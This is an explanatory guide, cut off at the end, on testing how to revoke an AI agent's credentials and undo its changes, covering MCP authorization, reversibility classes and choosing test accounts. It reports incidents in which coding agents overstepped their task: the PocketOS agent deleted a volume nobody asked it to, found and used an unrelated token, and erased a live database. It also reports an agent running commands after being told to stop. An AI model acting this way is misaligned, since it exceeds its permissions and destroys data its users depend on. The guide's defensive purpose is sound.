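# Testing how to revoke an AI agent's access and undo its changes before granting write access

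## What an AI connection is and why stopping it needs a rehearsal

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out in other systems, for example answering email, editing customer records or changing code. It needs a connection to each outside service it uses, which consists of the link to that service and the credentials and permissions that make the link work. Organisations often begin with read access, which lets the agent look things up. Write access is a larger step because it lets the agent create, change, send or delete things, so its mistakes change the organisation's own data. Before granting write access, an organisation can rehearse cutting the agent off and correcting what it did, using accounts where a failure does little harm.

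### How an agent reaches a service

An AI agent connects to a service as a client application, just as other apps do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes from this that established login and permission technology applies to agents too. Most of that technology is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. An agent differs from an ordinary app in the instructions it receives. Clicking a button in an app has one meaning, but an agent may receive a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice and has to interpret it before it requests anything.

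Many agents make their requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server gives the agent access to a service through a set of tools, which are named functions such as "search files" or "send message". The agent product contains the matching MCP client. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, gives the example of a desktop assistant that fetches a document from a file store. The assistant obtains a token from a separate authorization server and presents it to the file store, which checks it.

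The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification lays down the sequence, which in outline runs like this:

1. The client sends a request without a credential. The server refuses it and points the client towards the authorization server.
2. The client opens a browser page there. The user reviews the permissions the agent wants ("scopes", in OAuth's vocabulary) and consents. The record of that consent is the grant.
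3. The authorization server passes a code back through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for an access token and, in many cases, a refresh token.
4. The client attaches the access token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.

Access tokens are usually short-lived. A contributor to the specification, writing for the vendor Arcade, gives 15 minutes as one possible lifetime. A refresh token lasts longer, and the client can use it to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Long tasks need a refresh token or something similar because, as South notes, they may outlast the first access token. This also lets an agent keep working long after the person who consented has left.

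An agent's permissions can also grow. When an agent attempts an action its token doesn't cover, the server should name the missing scope in its refusal, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the client then request a new token covering both the old and new scopes. The specification's example of a missing scope is permission to write files. An agent that started with read access can therefore gain write access through a consent prompt during routine work, without anyone treating the change as a decision.

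Some connections do not follow this pattern. Authorization is optional in MCP, and programs that connect to a server over the local "stdio" channel take their credentials from the computer's environment instead, so there may be a key on the machine and no consent page. There can also be a second credential, because an MCP server that fronts a customer database has to log in to that database itself. South reported in October 2025 that this step often relied on custom arrangements. Revoking the agent's token for the MCP server may not revoke the server's own login.

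### Stopping, disconnecting, revoking and repairing

"Switching the agent off" can refer to four different actions, which take effect in different places.

| Action | Where it takes effect | What can remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | The program that runs the model | Valid tokens, other sessions, tasks already queued |
| Disconnecting it | The settings of the agent product | A grant and tokens that the service still accepts |
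| Revoking its credentials | The authorization server and the service | Other credentials within reach, changes already made |
| Repairing its effects | The data, and the people affected | Whatever nobody can take back |

Suppose an agent has spent an hour writing wrong phone numbers into customer records. An employee can end that session by closing the program, but a session on a colleague's laptop may have its own tokens. Removing the connection in the agent product's settings may delete the product's copy of a token without making the service reject it. Revocation makes the service reject the token, though sometimes after a delay. Even then, work in flight, meaning tasks the agent has already queued, scheduled or passed to another system, may still take effect. Stopping the agent also doesn't correct the phone numbers. That requires restoration, which returns the data to its earlier state.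 Where restoration is impossible, the organisation uses compensation, a further action such as a correction or a refund that makes up for the effect without erasing it.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 (on the 24th, according to the AI Incident Database), an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. Accounts of the deletion conflict, and the best evidence is in two first-hand statements. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, when the data was still missing and he was plainly furious. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at the hosting company, Railway, wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after the recovery, for an employer with a reputation to protect. The two statements still agree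 on how the deletion happened.

PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system immediately carried it out, deleting the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

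The deletion seemed to have destroyed the backups too. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, according to Crane, who quotes a line in Railway's documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could get, which was three months old, and on Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars for which the firms had no booking. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything more recent.

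Abdelwahab reports that the customer was eventually back online with all its data. He writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps separate offsite copies in case of hardware failure or disaster. He does not say which copies Railway used. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery to ABC News or in public posts. The recovery took 30 minutes once the two men were in contact on the Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery. Most of the delay came from finding out whether the data could be restored and reaching somebody who could start the restoration.

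The two statements differ on whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, so each one in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. The disagreement matters less than it might seem for learning from the case, because Crane believed he had a token for domain names and would not have discovered otherwise through ordinary use.

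Abdelwahab also discloses that a person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, ran at once and could not be undone. This matters for testing because the agent used the API. The company has since given the API the same 48-hour delay.

Later retellings differ from the first-hand statements. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent found an Amazon cloud key and then searched for the backups, whereas both first-hand statements describe a Railway token and one request. The agent's written "confession", which Crane published and many outlets repeated, is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, and session logs are a better guide. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane and published by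 a company that sells agent controls, sensibly points out that a fluent explanation given afterwards may have no causal connection with what happened.

### The case for testing before write access

A hypothetical firm of 40 people wants an agent to answer its support mailbox, update its 12,000 customer records and edit its shared drive. The agent can only read for now, but with write access it could make up to 30 changes a minute. The firm has to decide whether to rehearse revoking the agent's access and undoing its changes before it grants write access.

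One reason to rehearse is that the controls for stopping and undoing can fail without anyone noticing. Customers complain if the mailbox connection breaks, but a fault in the means of revoking it stays hidden until someone needs to use it. Railway's API had always executed a deletion as soon as it received a valid request, and a customer who knew only the dashboard could have gone for years without learning that the 48-hour undo did not apply to deletions made through the API. Telling the agent to stop is no more reliable. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. His account is second-hand and written in anger at the vendor, although he adds that a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced such limits.

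An agent can also finish deleting data before anyone has time to respond. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* relays a developer's complaint, from September 2026, that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or roughly 470 a second. The complaint comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is best treated as an allegation. The PocketOS deletion is better documented. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast by ordinary standards, but the deletion had been over for most of that time.

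Slower agents leave some room to intervene, and how much is a matter of arithmetic. Let *r* be the number of changes the agent makes per minute, *d* the minutes people need to notice a fault and act on it, and *w* the revocation window, which is the time between the act of revocation and the last request that still succeeds. The number of changes somebody will have to examine can then reach

*r* × (*d* + *w*),

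plus any work in flight. If the invented firm takes 20 minutes to notice and act, and the service goes on accepting requests for another 10, the total is 30 × 30, or 900 changes. Faults outside office hours are worse. At 30 changes a minute the agent could get through all 12,000 customer records in 400 minutes, so a fault that begins at six in the evening could have reached every one of them before one in the morning. The firm knows *r* from the agent's settings. It can only guess at *d* and *w* until it has tried.

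The remaining premise is that a failure does little harm if it is found on test data. If revocation fails on an account full of made-up customers, the firm loses an afternoon and deletes the account. PocketOS discovered its problems while rental customers were standing at the counter. The premise holds only if the agent cannot reach anything real from the test account. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database. It could do so because a credential within its reach also worked on production.

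These premises support rehearsing while the agent can still read the real data but write only to the test data. Crane and Abdelwahab mostly propose preventive remedies, such as narrower tokens and delayed deletion. These are sensible, but they don't replace a rehearsal, because prevention also relies on assumptions that need checking. Crane thought he had a token for managing domains. Had he used it to delete an empty volume in a scratch project, he would have learned within a minute that the token could delete volumes and that the deletion was final. A test is informative about an agent only if it uses the same interface and credentials that the agent will use. A tester who deleted the empty volume through the dashboard would have seen the 48-hour undo and been falsely reassured.

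### Whether a documented "disconnect" button is enough

A manager may still reasonably object that the provider already has a "disconnect" or "remove access" button, explains in its documentation what the button does, and has surely tested it more thoroughly than a 40-person firm could. Much of this is right. The firm has no particular reason to think the button is broken, and any rehearsal should begin with reading the documentation.

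The button typically withdraws only one application's access to one service. The PocketOS agent used a token that Crane had made for a different purpose, so removing the agent from a list of connected applications would have left that token working. Where an MCP server holds its own login to a database, that login may keep working too. Two services that both follow the Model Context Protocol specification can differ in how soon they stop accepting a token, because the specification doesn't cover how the authorization server is implemented. The button also doesn't undo changes the agent has already made, some of which, such as a sent message or a payment, may be impossible to reverse.

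Documentation is also weak evidence because it describes what a provider intends to happen in the cases its writers considered. Railway customers in early April 2026 could have made two mistakes that were not visible from the outside. Those who relied on the dashboard's undo would have been too confident about deletions, and those who relied on the warning about wiped volumes would have been too pessimistic about backups, since Railway turned out to be able to recover the data.

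*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts about systems that act on a user's behalf and recorded whether a reader could identify particular functions in each. The artifacts were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Recovery counted as clearly present only if the artifact described a way to undo, pause, compensate for or otherwise repair what the agent had done. Retrying the task did not count. Recovery or rollback was clearly present in 2 artifacts, partial in 38, unclear in 20, absent in 2 and not applicable in 1. Far more artifacts were clear about the tools through which the agent acted (40) and the records it left behind (37). Both clear cases of recovery were research papers rather than the other sources, which are closer to what a buyer would read.

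Shi and DiFranzo warn that these figures do not estimate how common recovery mechanisms are. The systems behind the artifacts may have unpublished controls, and many of the papers had other aims. The sample was also purposive, one person did the main coding, and no second person completed a check of it. The review does support the narrower conclusion that readers of such material will usually learn what an agent can do but seldom how to repair what it has done. The invented firm should not count on finding a recovery procedure in the documentation, but the provider may be able to help even if none is documented, so the rehearsal should include the provider's support desk.

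Shi and DiFranzo advise classifying each type of action before deployment by whether its effects are reversible, can only be compensated for, can be paused, or are irreversible. The harder an effect is to repair, the more evidence and independent review they want before the agent may cause it. They do not ask for the same safeguards everywhere, because an agent that deletes files needs rollback, while one that only runs read-only queries may have little need for it.

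## Listing what the agent could change and how each change could be undone

Shi and DiFranzo recommend sorting an agent's actions by reversibility, which requires first identifying those actions. A product description such as "manages your inbox" is too vague because it could include both saving a draft and sending it, which need very different repairs.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can supply a more detailed list. Under the MCP schema, a client sends a "tools/list" request and receives each tool's name, description and accepted arguments, plus any hints about its behaviour. The list may arrive in several pages. It may also change later, and the server notifies only clients that have asked to be told. The tester should therefore fetch every page, date the result and fetch it again before relying on it. If a connection doesn't use MCP, the tester has to work from the provider's API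 documentation and the permissions on the consent page.

### Making the inventory

For each tool, the tester writes down:

1. Everything a call can alter, including through optional arguments.
2. Whatever the service then does automatically, such as sending a notification or copying the change to another system.
3. The exact steps that would reverse the change.
4. Who could take those steps with the permissions they hold today.
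5. How long the steps remain possible, for instance before a recycle bin empties.

The second item takes some searching, because the tool list won't show automations that a colleague set up years ago in the service behind a tool. The tester has to look through that service's settings for rules, synchronisations and webhooks (messages that one system sends another when something changes).

The inventory also needs a row for every credential the agent can reach. A list of the PocketOS agent's tools would not have included the stray token it used. Each row should record everything the credential permits, even if its owner created it for a narrower purpose.

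Going through every tool is tedious, but picking out the dangerous ones by name could miss most of them. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Their scanner searched MCP servers' source code and flagged suspicious tools based on verbs, descriptions, hints and confirmation steps. In 40 code repositories whose tools they also listed in full, the scanner missed 83% of the destructive ones, even though it had more information than a person skimming a list of names would have.

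Even a full description of a tool can mislead. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions do not match their code and notes that the cause may be ordinary documentation drift. For a tool that matters, the tester should check the description by trying the call on invented data. This check is increasingly worthwhile because agents now use tools largely to change things. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that directly modify outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

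### Five classes of reversibility

Each action on the list needs a label that people will understand in the same way. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Name | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | The actor can put the earlier state back exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
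| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials or availability also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act without a person's authorisation |

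The class describes a call that works as requested, so it covers an agent that enters the wrong phone number but not a faulty tool that corrupts the record while saving it. It also measures only recoverability. A compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so the organisation has to judge severity separately.

R1 is the class that would let an agent work unsupervised, and Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for it. A version history or a copy made before the call must contain the full earlier state. The actor must already have the right to restore that state without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that stores old phone numbers meets the first requirement, but it doesn't give anyone the right to restore them or show whether a courier has already called the wrong number.

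The second requirement makes the class depend on the actor and the interface. Deleting a Railway volume in the dashboard was close to R1, because the customer could undo it without help, while the same deletion through the API was R3 at best. An inventory therefore needs a separate entry for each interface.

An organisation can sometimes move a change into a more reversible class by saving a copy first. Waghmare and Sufi allow a deployment to treat an edit as R1 if the deployment saves the earlier state, confirms the copy before the call and keeps it for a stated period. If the copy fails, the edit returns to its original class. They do not allow this for disclosures, because a backup cannot take back information that somebody has already read.

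### Why one tool can have several classes

A database tool that accepts any query can count customers or delete the customer table, depending on the query the agent sends. Labelling the tool R0 because people mostly use it for counting would be reckless, but if every call were labelled R4, the agent would need permission even to count customers.

Waghmare and Sufi classify each tool by the broadest effect it can have, and lower the class only for narrow forms of call that a rule positively identifies. For example, a file-editing tool can drop to R0 when the agent asks only for a preview. Their software tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. A call that matches no rule keeps the tool's base class, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4 unless it carries hints from a trusted source. Checking that a call contains no dangerous words is not enough, because a query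 that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can call a function that changes data.

Optional arguments are easy to overlook. During the study, an AI assistant recommended R0 for browser_find, a tool for searching a web page, and missed an option that writes the output to a named file. The classification software passed all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the software's own rules. Passing therefore shows that the software follows its rules, but not whether those rules are right.

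The risk of a call can also depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent that has read customer data could leak some of it just by fetching a web page, because it could put the data in the address it requests. The software can therefore raise such a call to R4 once the session has read data, unless the organisation has approved the destination. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs against this rule. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a rule that asked before every write. It also made nine more approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs. All 11 additional catches came from treating web reads as possible leaks, so the rule's advantage depends on whether that treatment suits the organisation's own tools.

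### What the registry's labels can support

Waghmare and Sufi also publish a registry that applies the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It lists 333 tools (62%) as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. Among the 203 tools that change something, 57% are labelled irreversible (R4) and only 15% restorable (R1). These figures do not measure how often agents take irreversible actions. Each label reflects a tool's broadest effect, and many R4 tools will have milder uses.

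The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared and audited with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, including every R1 and R2 label, and left two unrated for lack of evidence about how the tools worked. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi kept 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. Sufi moved 15 of the other R1 labels to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

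The review oversampled the disputed classes, R1 and R2, which made up a third of the tools reviewed but only 9% of the registry, so it doesn't show that half the registry is wrong. The review also wasn't independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it.

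The review gives a tester a reason to distrust the word "restorable" in particular. Whether an edit is R1 depends on facts about the organisation that a public registry cannot contain, such as whether version history is on and what the agent's account may write. A firm can use the registry to find effects it had not thought of, but it should work out and test its own R1 labels.

### What MCP's own hints add

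MCP has a smaller set of labels for the same purpose. A server's developer can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, covering whether it only reads, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, the defaults are deliberately cautious, so a tool without hints is assumed to be one that may change and destroy things, do further damage if repeated, and reach outside parties.

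Waghmare and Sufi mapped the hints to their own classes to see how much the two vocabularies agreed. They put read-only tools in R0. Of the remaining tools, they put open-world ones in R4, destructive closed-world ones in R3, and non-destructive closed-world ones in R1. No tools went in R2, because no hint covers compensation.

The converted hints disagreed with the registry on 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, or about a quarter. The hints were stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. The two agreed mostly on tools that only read. Among the 178 comparable tools that the registry lists as changing something, they matched on 83, less than half. Ten tools labelled R4 had a read-only hint. If an organisation required approval from R2 upwards, switching from the registry to the hints would remove the approval step for 20 tools and add one for 41. Since the registry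 consists of drafts, nobody knows which side is right, but a tester should examine any tool on which they differ.

Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random, of which 195 started. These offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of the tools had no hints. Of the servers that started, 72 gave hints for every tool and 122 gave none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that 26% of the tools had none. A single publisher supplied 45% of the 98,291 tools and filled in every hint on all of them. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47%. Only 3.1% of all the tools had a hint marking them as destructive.

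The hints also come from the server's author, and the blog post warns that a dishonest author can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. A destructive hint is still a good reason to examine a tool early, but tools from an unfamiliar server need examining even if they are marked read-only.

### Simpler schemes, and searching for an inverse at run time

Five classes may seem a lot for a 40-person firm, and two papers use fewer. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. An action is reversible if a second action can restore exactly what was there before. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a follow-up can make the result acceptable. *Task-State Governance* (2026) uses only the last three classes and adds a preview that marks which steps a rollback cannot undo.

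Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. In MCP's hints, the word means that repeating a call has no additional effect. Deleting a file also fits that definition, so a tester who took the MCP hint as a sign of safety would approve deletions.

The schemes also differ on email. Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate delivery to an outsider as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter class is safer for deciding what an agent may do alone, because the customer still has the first message after a correction.

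The bigger loss in the shorter schemes is R3, because they record whether a change can be reversed but not who may reverse it. That matters in cases like PocketOS, where recovery depended on somebody at another company. A small organisation could use the four words as long as its inventory also names who may reverse each change.

Another approach skips fixed labels and looks for an inverse each time the agent is about to act. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that does this. For each tool that changes something, a person first records how its effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, the software consults those records and the current state of the data, and tries to assemble a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step receives a score between 0 and 1:

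- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the record.
- An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a deadline, scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *l* stands for what is lost, for example a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible step or an outside side effect scores 0.

The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks the call if this score is below 0.80 or no complete sequence exists. With *w* = 0.9 and a loss of *l* = 0.1, a compensating step scores 0.81 and passes. With a loss of 0.2, it would score 0.72, and the gate would block the call.

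Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They measured how well each model completed its tasks, not how much harm the gate prevented. Average scores improved with the gate in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six did worse on the retail tasks, plausibly because the gate blocked returns and exchanges that customers had legitimately asked for.

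A further experiment suggests that refusing more changes, rather than the search, may account for the whole benefit. Kang and colleagues restricted one model's airline gate to exact inverses. The airline records contained none, so the gate refused nearly every change, yet the improvement was about the same as with the full search (0.087 against 0.080). POLAR also never carries out the inverse it finds, so a wrong entry in the hand-written records can lead it to approve a call that nobody can undo. An organisation that wanted such a gate would still have to make the inventory first and check that the recovery steps work.

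### The inventory for the invented firm

The hypothetical firm gives its agent a support employee's permissions and judges each action from that position. The table covers eight of the actions that change something. The software's behaviour and all the time limits are invented, so a real firm would have to look up its own.

| Action | What follows automatically | Class | Recovery route | Time limit | Who can act |
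|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Nothing | R1 | Delete the draft | None | Any support employee |
| Send a reply to a customer | The customer receives it | R4 | Send a correction or telephone | None, but delay makes it worse | Support lead |
| Change a phone number | Nothing | R1 | Write back the old number from the record's history | 90 days | Any support employee |
| Change an email address | A confirmation goes to the new address | R4 | Write back the old address; the confirmation stays sent | 90 days for the address | Any support employee |
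| Create a customer record | The system issues a customer number | R2 | Delete the record and accept a gap in the numbering | None | Any support employee |
| Delete a customer record | Open support tickets lose their link to the customer | R3 | Restore from the recycle bin and relink the tickets by hand | 30 days | Administrator only |
| Edit a shared document | Nothing | R1 | Restore the earlier version, provided nobody has edited it since | 30 days | Any support employee |
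| Share a folder with an outside address | An invitation with a link goes out | R4 | Withdraw the sharing; the recipient may keep copies | None | Folder owner |

The phone number and the email address are arguments to the same tool, yet changing the phone number is R1 and changing the email address is R4. Waghmare and Sufi's convention would put both in R1, because it ignores notifications that are incidental to a change. The firm is stricter because the automatic confirmation would send a customer's details to a stranger if the address were mistyped. It could switch off the confirmation, and the email change would then meet the requirements for R1. Zhai and colleagues argue more generally that better tools, unlike a better model, can reduce the harm from actions already taken, for instance by adding ways to compensate or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

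The time limits are useful only if the firm compares them with how long a mistake could go unnoticed. A wrong phone number, for example, may go unnoticed until somebody dials it. If the firm rings most customers once a year, the 90-day history will often have expired by then, making an R1 action harder or impossible to undo.

The classes also describe one call at a time. If an employee needs two minutes to look up and restore a phone number, undoing the 900 changes from the earlier calculation would take 30 hours. The firm should find out whether the customer database can restore many records at once, and whether a support employee may use that function. If only the administrator can, a large batch of phone number changes belongs in R3. The administrator is also the only person who can restore deleted records, so the firm needs a deputy or should assume that recovery will have to wait when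 the administrator is on holiday.

Most of these entries will begin as statements copied from documentation, and the firm should word them so that a test can prove them wrong. For example, "A support employee can restore last week's phone number through the interface the agent uses" is specific enough to test, while "Version history available" is too vague. Waghmare and Sufi ask for the same precision. One of their own draft R1 labels failed such a test because the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a version-control system, did not fully restore the earlier state.

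## Choosing disposable or low-impact accounts for the tests

To test an entry such as "A support employee can restore last week's phone number", a tester has to change a phone number and try to restore it. The test account should be one where a failed attempt does little harm, but it should also resemble the real account closely enough for the result to apply there. These needs conflict, because an account that shares nothing with production may also lack the settings and automations that would make a recovery fail.

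There are five main choices. Some involve a tenant, which is one organisation's area of a cloud service, with its own users, settings and data.

| Where to test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated service | No real data or recipients behind it | Reveals nothing about the real service's delays or restore functions |
| Vendor's sandbox or payment test mode | Runs the vendor's own software without moving money | The vendor simulates or switches off some features |
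| Disposable account in a separate tenant | The tester can change tenant-wide settings without touching production | Somebody has to copy settings, licences and data volume across |
| Disposable account in the live tenant | The organisation's real policies and automations apply | Those automations, or a broad permission, can reach real data |
| Low-impact real account | Has real history, sharing and retention | A failed test damages something real |

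### Emulators and vendor sandboxes

An emulated service is a program that returns the replies a real service would give. ToolEmu, a research system, uses a language model to generate these replies, so a tester can try an agent on a bank account or a mail server without building either. Emulation is useful for early tests of the agent's behaviour, such as whether it deletes duplicate records when asked only to list them. It can't show how long the real service would keep accepting a revoked token, because the emulator's maker sets that delay.

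An emulator is safe only if the agent has no route out of it. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an agent whose first approach fails may try another tool or service, and may then find the open internet useful. Lu recommends independently checking that restrictions on access to live systems work. On an employee's laptop, for example, the tester could log in to the agent's user account and try to open the files where other programs keep their passwords.

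A vendor's sandbox runs the vendor's own software but blocks or simulates its outside effects. According to *Testing use cases*, by the payments company Stripe, a customer can create up to five "general sandboxes", each with its own settings. Testers can make payments and refunds there with test cards, without moving any money. An administrator can invite someone to a sandbox without giving that person access to the live account. Stripe's *Sandboxes* also describes a command that lets a coding agent create an anonymous sandbox without registering an account, although the firm running the tests would have to add its own settings.

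Stripe's older test mode is riskier because it shares some settings with live mode, so a tester who changes a setting there may also change it for real customers. Many pages show a notice and lock the live settings. If a page shows neither that notice nor a test-data banner, Stripe tells users to assume that their changes also affect live mode. Stripe recommends general sandboxes for new integrations.

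Sandboxes can also send email to real people. Salesforce, which makes customer database software, warns that some of its sandboxes can email people outside the organisation. New ones send only system messages, such as password resets, but older ones may have a different setting, and the administrator has to check it again whenever the sandbox takes a fresh copy of production. Oracle's *Setting Preferences for Sandbox Email* explains that one sandbox option in NetSuite, its business software suite, still sends order notices to the shopper rather than the logged-in employee. Other options redirect or block all messages. *Sandbox emails are only sent to your registered email domain* (2024), from the payments company Paddle, describes a safer default. Customer emails from a sandbox go only to addresses at the account holder's registered domain, and Paddle forwards any others to the account's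 main address.

### Separate tenant or live tenant

Microsoft (2026) recommends a separate tenant for trying out risky changes to Entra, its login and permission service. The test tenant has its own administrators and audit logs, so a mistake there should not directly affect production. However, somebody has to secure a second directory and may have to buy more licences.

Guest accounts weaken the separation between the test and production tenants. If employees enter the test tenant as guests, using their production logins, an attacker who takes over one of those logins can damage the test tenant too. An administrator who revokes an employee's production credentials may also unexpectedly cut off that person's access to the test tenant. This could spoil a revocation test, because the tester might think the test tenant's controls had removed the access. An older Microsoft set-up guide suggests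 guest accounts for convenience. The newer guidance includes the alternative of a local account with its own credentials, which is better for revocation tests.

A disposable account in the live tenant is often enough for testing an agent that acts on behalf of one user, but it is a poor choice for an agent that connects as itself with an administrator's consent. That consent applies to the whole tenant, and Microsoft warns that these permissions are hard to narrow safely. An agent with permission to write to every mailbox can reach the managing director's even if the tester has pointed it at a test mailbox. Microsoft also advises against using the live tenant if configuration changes could disrupt production or if the extra load would exceed the tenant's service limits. Even without these problems, production administrators can open or alter the test resources at any time.

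### What makes a real account low-impact

Whether an account is low-impact depends on what it can reach, and how seldom people use it is a poor guide. For example, if a firm's bank sends password resets to a mailbox that nobody has opened for a year, anyone who controls that mailbox may be able to get into the bank account. Disuse can make the damage worse, because nobody will notice it.

The tester should therefore trace what the account can affect:

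- the data it can read or change, including through groups and shared folders;
- the people it can message, and whether they would believe the message;
- the money it can spend or commit;
- other accounts whose passwords it can reset;
- the automations that a change in it can trigger.

Automations can endanger real data even when the test record is fake. Suppose a tester creates a fake customer in the firm's live database but enters a real customer's email address. An automation then merges the two records because they share an email address. When the tester deletes the "test" record, that also deletes the real customer's order history, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

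### The July 2026 database mix-up

In late July 2026 a coding agent erased a developer's live database after treating it as disposable. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the opening of the developer's Reddit post, published under the name Alone_Ad_3375. The developer had decided to try Claude Code and wrote that within ten minutes it had "wiped my entire database". Older models used on the same project had never done so.

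Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report that draws on the post, gives the fullest account. The developer had connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 directly to the project's live database, hosted by Supabase, and had allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used "prisma migrate diff", a command from the database tool Prisma that replays the project's past structural changes in a "shadow database", which Prisma's *About the shadow database* defines as a second, temporary database. The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database, as it would any shadow database, and started rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of files.

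All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews, nearly 130 records of software tools and 21 saved comparisons. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared because the outdated files did not describe them. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer recovered more from copies elsewhere, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), published by the security vendor Secure.com, attributes the recovery to luck, because the data happened to be recreatable. The AI Incident Database records that the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, so it is unclear how much was permanently lost.

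Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains why the Prisma command gave no warning. Prisma wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because that database is supposed to be disposable. Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting providers do not allow this, so the user has to enter an address by hand. If the user enters the address of a real database there, Prisma can erase it. Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, but a Railway customer's report supports the explanation. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes entering a production address in the same field and losing every table.

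As at PocketOS, the agent had a credential that worked on live data. With one that opened only a test database, the same command would have produced an error message. Two other cases from 2026 had a similar weakness:

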